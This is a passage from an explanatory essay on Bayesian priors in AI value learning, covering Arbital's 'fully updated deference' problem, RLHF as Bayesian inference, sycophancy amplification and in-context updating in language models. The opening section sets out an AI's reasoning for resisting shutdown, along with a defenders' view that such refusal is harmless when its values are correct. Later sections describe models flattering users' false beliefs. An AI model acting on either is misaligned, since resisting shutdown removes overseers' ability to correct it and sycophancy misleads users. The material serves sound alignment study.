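That possibility underlies a well-known objection to relying on uncertainty for safety. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference on AI alignment, describes an AI that considers three possible sets of values equally likely and believes that humans act on the right one. When people try to switch it off while it is pursuing the first set, the AI concludes that the first set is wrong and that the other two are equally likely.

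Shutting down may now look attractive to the AI, because a compromise between the two remaining sets could do badly under both, while humans will pursue the right one, even if less skilfully. But the AI could also avoid shutdown, watch people until it knows which set is right, and then pursue that set itself. A sufficiently capable AI will expect this to work better than leaving the job to humans, so it has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is still uncertain which set is right.

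Arbital argues that an AI made to believe it can't learn any more would have no reason to defer to humans, because it defers only if it thinks human behaviour reflects the right values, and in that case it could learn them by watching. Uncertainty that no observation could resolve doesn't make the AI defer either, since it averages over the possibilities and acts on the result.

Defenders of the approach reply that an AI does no harm by refusing to shut down if it has correctly learned people's values and can serve them better by staying on. They argue that the refusal is harmful only if the AI has learned the wrong values, which suggests that its prior excludes the truth or its human model is wrong. On this view, the objection restates the difficulty of specifying the prior and the human model.

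The running example supports this reply. Suppose a stricter privacy setting is worth θ − 2.5, which is −0.5 for this person. A learner with accurate ratings and the right human model estimates θ at 2 and never proposes the setting. If the ratings are one point too high and the learner doesn't account for this, it estimates θ at 3 and values the setting at +0.5. After a thousand ratings, the width of its belief is 0.06, so it assigns almost no value to asking, whether the prior was narrow or wide. If the person objects, the learner will probably dismiss the objection, because with β = 1 it expects people to reject an action worth 0.5 by mistake 38% of the time.

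Critics can accept all of this and still object, because they want an off switch as insurance against a badly specified prior or human model. A system that defers only because it is uncertain stops deferring just as it becomes confident in its mistake. According to Arbital, a prior that reliably led to the right values would indeed largely solve the problem, but any prior that people can currently write down would probably lead to very different values.

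The defenders' best argument is that full updating is a limit, and a system may remain far from it for a long time. During that time, uncertainty gives the system reasons to ask and to wait, and researchers may be able to improve their models of people as fast as the systems improve. This hope is reasonable for a system whose developers keep checking and revising it, but less so for one that learns quickly and acts without supervision.

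Developers can also slow the loss of deference by allowing for errors in the human model. If the wide learner allows for a systematic error of width 1 and the ratings are one point too high, its estimate still ends at 2.7, but its belief about θ keeps a width of 0.95. It values the stricter setting at 0.2, and a perfect answer about that setting is still worth 0.29. But the answer helps only if it is free of the error that affects the ratings. Each answer also narrows the learner's belief, which reduces its incentive to ask again.

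## Pretrained language models as priors

Language models also learn from human preferences, but their developers start from a pretrained model instead of writing down a prior mean or width. The pretrained model has learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, so it already makes some answers far more likely than others. Training on human preferences then shifts those probabilities. The standard method penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, and the result has the same form as Bayes' rule.

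### The divergence penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model first learns to score answers from people's comparisons, using the logistic choice model. The language model then trains to earn high scores while staying close to a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before this training. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y, π(y) the probability under the trained model and r(y) the learned reward. Training aims to maximise

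J(π) = E[r(y)] − λ × KL(π, π₀)

E is the average over the trained model's answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the same answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every answer, and large when the trained model often gives answers that the reference model almost never gives. The weight λ sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given divergence.

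Without the KL penalty, the best policy is to give the single highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. In practice, this collapse onto one answer makes the text repetitive and less fluent.

A short proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) finds the best policy when there is a penalty. Both terms of J are averages over the same answers, so they combine into one:

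J(π) = −λ × E[ln( π(y) / (π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ)) )]

The expression π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) becomes a probability distribution once it is divided by its total over all answers, Z. Call that distribution π\*. Then

J(π) = −λ × KL(π, π\*) + λ × ln Z

The last term doesn't depend on π, and a divergence is never below zero, so J is highest when π equals π\*:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

Earlier work on control problems had produced this formula, and Korbak and colleagues used it to interpret language model training as Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/λ) takes the place of the likelihood, and Z normalizes the result. The exponential is the same as in the Boltzmann model of human choice, with 1/λ in place of the rationality coefficient β. The trained model therefore picks answers as a noisily rational person would, except that each answer is also weighted by its probability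 under the reference model.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the better one earns 2 more units of reward. The reference model gives the worse answer probability 0.99 and the better answer 0.01. Training multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(2/λ).

| Penalty weight λ | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 1 | 1% |
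| 2 | 2.7 | 3% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 36% |
| 0.44 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 22,000 | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 485 million | Over 99.9999% |

The two answers are equally likely when 2/λ equals the natural logarithm of 99, which gives λ = 0.44. If the reward comes from the choice model with β = 1, a gap of 2 means that people prefer the better answer 88% of the time. A model trained with λ = 1 would give that answer only 7% of the time. For it to give both answers equally often, people would have to prefer the better one 99% of the time.

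### Where the analogy fails

The reference model is a prior over answers, whereas the priors in the privacy example were over values. Its probabilities reflect how often an answer follows a prompt in the training text, so a mistake can be very probable just because it is common. The trained model's probabilities don't measure uncertainty about what people want either. If a model gives the better answer 7% of the time, that doesn't mean it assigns a 7% probability to people preferring that answer. Variety in a model's answers therefore doesn't give it the reasons to ask questions or accept shutdown that a wide prior over values would.

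More data also have a different effect here than in the privacy example, where each rating added to the weight of the evidence while the prior's weight stayed the same. More comparisons make the estimate of the reward gap more precise, but the gap stays at 2. With λ fixed at 1, the better answer gets 7% of the probability whether the reward model learned from a thousand comparisons or a million. A Bayesian with just three independent pieces of evidence, each multiplying the odds by 7.4, would give it 80%. A developer who wants the reference model's influence to fade has to lower λ.

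Bayes' rule doesn't determine how far to lower λ. In the privacy example, the noise in the ratings determined how much weight they deserved, but developers choose λ. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives limited guidance on such choices. It also doesn't explain why, in experiments, expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence during training.

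The formula describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that an explicit penalty often makes little practical difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from the reference. It cites evidence that the penalty increases the learned reward at a given distance but not the true reward. A common training algorithm also limits the size of each step, so the starting model can keep much of its influence even when λ is zero.

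### How preference training amplifies sycophancy

A strong reference model can protect against mistakes in the feedback, just as a narrow prior with a good centre limited the damage from inflated ratings. One such case is sycophancy, where a model endorses a user's belief even when it is false. Sycophancy often gets worse after training on human preferences, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which it does.

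Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. For the optimal policy π\*,

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/λ)) / E[exp(r/λ)]

where the covariance and the average are both over the reference model's answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(r/λ) than corrections do. The table shows the rate of agreement after training if every agreeing answer earns 1 more reward than every correction.

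| Agreement before training | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 99.98% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 96% |

Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly vanishes when the reference model is confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes. But the second row shows that with a weak enough penalty, even a model that almost never agreed at first ends up agreeing nearly always.

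When the penalty is strong, training favors whichever kind of answer has the higher average reward, but a few answers with extreme rewards can reverse this when the penalty is weak. Suppose corrections all score 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 5. At λ = 1, training makes agreement less common. At λ = 0.5, it makes agreement much more common, because the rare high-scoring answers dominate the average of exp(r/λ).

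The bias in the reward comes from the raters. If the choice model describes them correctly, the average reward favours agreement exactly when the average log-odds of preferring an agreeing answer to a correction is positive. It isn't enough for raters to prefer agreement in most pairs. If they choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth, the average reward slightly favours correction. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find agreement more supportive or may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

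To see how often rewards favour agreement, they took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For every prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favoured it and fell on the others. This supports the predicted direction of the effect, but the experiment used selection in place of the penalised training in the theory.

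Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. The smallest amount that stops agreement from rising is λ × ln(m₁/m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/λ) for agreeing and correcting answers. In the table's example, this amount is 1, and subtracting it returns the two models to 20% and 0.1%. The repair therefore leaves whatever sycophancy the reference model already had. It also needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training, and they did not test whether it preserves the other benefits of preference training.

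### Priors inside the reward model

The reward model has its own prior, which affects what it learns from the comparisons. Fitting rewards by maximum likelihood amounts to using a flat prior. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* that rewards can then grow without limit, as the estimate for privacy did when every choice was the same.

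Xu and colleagues instead put a Beta prior on the probability that a piece of behaviour beats an average competitor. Its two parameters act like counts of imaginary wins and losses. With one of each, it is the uniform prior that kept the estimate for privacy at 2.4 after ten identical choices. They learn the two parameters from the same comparisons that then update the prior. This uses the data twice, which could make the learner overconfident. Still, in simulated mazes and robot control, their method did better than the alternatives, especially in the worst cases, because it steered the agent away from behaviour with uncertain rewards.

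*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* makes the prior fade with evidence, unlike the fixed penalty on the language model. Its reward model reads up to 16 example comparisons before judging a new pair of answers, and outputs both a predicted preference and a measure of confidence. During training, a penalty pulls this output towards a uniform prior, with a weight of λ/N for N examples. For a comparison whose outcome is known, the ideal prediction is

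(1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

With λ = 1, that is 67% after one example and 94% after 16. Once trained, the model adapts to new examples without changing its weights. More examples raised its accuracy on a standard test of reward models from 60.5% to 70.8%.

A width can also be added to a reward model after ordinary training. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) uses a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the best-fitting weights and makes it narrower in directions where the posterior curves more sharply. Each answer then has a normal distribution of possible rewards, centred on the ordinary score. Penalising uncertainty reduces the language model's incentive to give unfamiliar answers that the reward model may score too highly. But if raters consistently reward agreement, more comparisons will lead the reward model to give agreement a high reward with less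 uncertainty, so this penalty won't remove sycophancy.

Starting weights are a less visible source of prior beliefs. Reward models usually begin as copies of language models, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that they keep some of the original model's leanings. The researchers had ten leading reward models, built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based models to words about relationships. In one pair trained by the same developer on the same preference data, the Gemma-based model scored "Love" highest and the Llama-based model scored "Freedom" highest.

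The underlying language models already differed in the same way before any training to follow instructions. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both families, using identical settings but varying the source and amount of preference data, and describe the inherited bias as "surprisingly durable". The bias probably persists because ordinary comparisons of answers seldom depend on the relative worth of love and freedom, so the preference data do little to reduce the starting weights' influence on that question. Choosing a base model therefore partly means choosing a prior over values, although nobody has specified that prior's width.

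### Inferring values from the conversation

A language model can also learn about a person during a conversation, without changing its weights. The pretrained model supplies a prior about the user, and the messages supply the evidence. Researchers have tested whether models combine the two as Bayes' rule requires, mostly using open models of up to 70 billion parameters. Those models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, so the results may not apply to the newer ones.

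Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, started with a simpler unknown, the bias of a coin. Across 50 ways of asking for a flip, every model they tested favoured heads. When told how biased the coin was, models without instruction training barely changed their predictions and still gave heads a probability of about 60–80%. Showing models actual flips worked better. As few as three flips made a significant difference, but even 100 did not fully correct the predictions.

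Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to poor priors, but their own measurements suggest another cause. They showed the models 50 flips of a coin that favoured heads, followed by 50 of one that favoured tails. The models' predictions matched those of a Bayesian who multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence, including the prior, by a factor γ at each new flip. The best-fitting γ ranged from 0.31 for a small Gemma model to 0.91 for a version of Mistral 7B. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.88, which leaves the prior with only 8% of its weight after 20 flips.

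A learner with such a short memory soon loses its starting bias, but its estimate keeps fluctuating. With γ = 0.88, its estimate of a fair coin's probability of heads would keep a typical random error of about 13 percentage points, compared with 5 points for a learner that weighted 100 flips equally. If the models discount steady evidence in the same way, some of their error after 100 flips comes from forgetting rather than from the prior.

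*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found a different error in seven Llama and Qwen models that saw 100 coin flips one at a time. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%. The larger models often overshot, moving towards 0% or 100% when the coin's true rate was 25% or 75%. A Beta prior, the usual choice here, can't explain overshooting in both directions, since it always leaves the estimate between the prior mean and the observed rate. The error must come from how these models use the evidence, unless their priors have a more unusual shape.

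In a second test, the models read 50 film ratings from one user, worked out which of four types the user belonged to, and predicted the user's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues measured how far the models' probabilities were from those of an exact Bayesian, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100. The largest Llama model was closer to the Bayesian than the smallest on the user's type (45 versus 61) but further away on the predicted rating (53 versus 28). Some distance was unavoidable, because the models saw only average ratings for each type while the Bayesian calculation used the full distributions.

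### Teaching models to update

The closest test to the privacy example involves an assistant that recommends flights. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) simulated 624 users with different preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user wanted. After each round, the researchers tested it on 100 new sets of flights, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

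Most of the original models learned little. Gemma 2 9B scored 37% after both one and five rounds, and 30 rounds did not help. The best, Llama 3 70B, rose from 45% to 58%. An exact Bayesian model with a uniform prior over sets of preferences rose from 58% to 81%.

Gemma was least accurate for users whose preferences were far from its prior mean. Qiu and colleagues asked it for its beliefs about users before any interaction, then compared those beliefs with each user's true preferences. Its final accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points for each unit of distance from its prior mean, on a scale where most distances lay between 0 and 2. A good prior mean could hide a failure to learn. When 500 real people chose flights, the original models did well from the start, probably because most people want cheap flights, but they did not improve as they saw more choices.

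The researchers then trained models on example conversations. Some showed an assistant that always knew the right answer, and others showed the Bayesian assistant's best guesses, which were often wrong in early rounds. To test the effect of a wrong prior, the researchers also gave the Bayesian assistant either Gemma's own prior or its opposite.

| Training of Gemma 2 9B | After one round | After five rounds |
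|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% |
| Correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Bayesian guesses, uniform prior | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian guesses, Gemma's own prior | 51% | 71% |
| Bayesian guesses, opposite prior | 50% | 66% |

Training with a teacher that had the wrong prior reduced the final accuracy by 5 to 10 points, but the model still did far better than before training and better than the one trained on correct answers. In this task, learning to update mattered more than having the right prior. The skill also carried over to recommending hotels and real products, though accuracy was lower than with training on the new task.

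In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined what this training changes inside Gemma. They confirmed that the version trained on Bayesian guesses matched the exact Bayesian's recommendations more often than the version trained on correct answers (84% of the time versus 69%). They then altered the models' internal activity to insert a prior belief about the user, such as a strong liking for low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when Bayes' rule said it should. The Bayesian-trained model responded correctly 77% of the time, averaged equally over cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should not. The other model was correct 52% of the time, close to chance. Random alterations of the same size had almost no effect.

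Tsvilodub and colleagues also read each model's beliefs from its internal activity and calculated the best recommendation directly from them. This raised the match with the exact Bayesian by 2 percentage points for the Bayesian-trained model and by 9 for the model trained on correct answers. The latter contained information about the user that its recommendations did not use, while most of the Bayesian-trained model's remaining errors came from the beliefs themselves.
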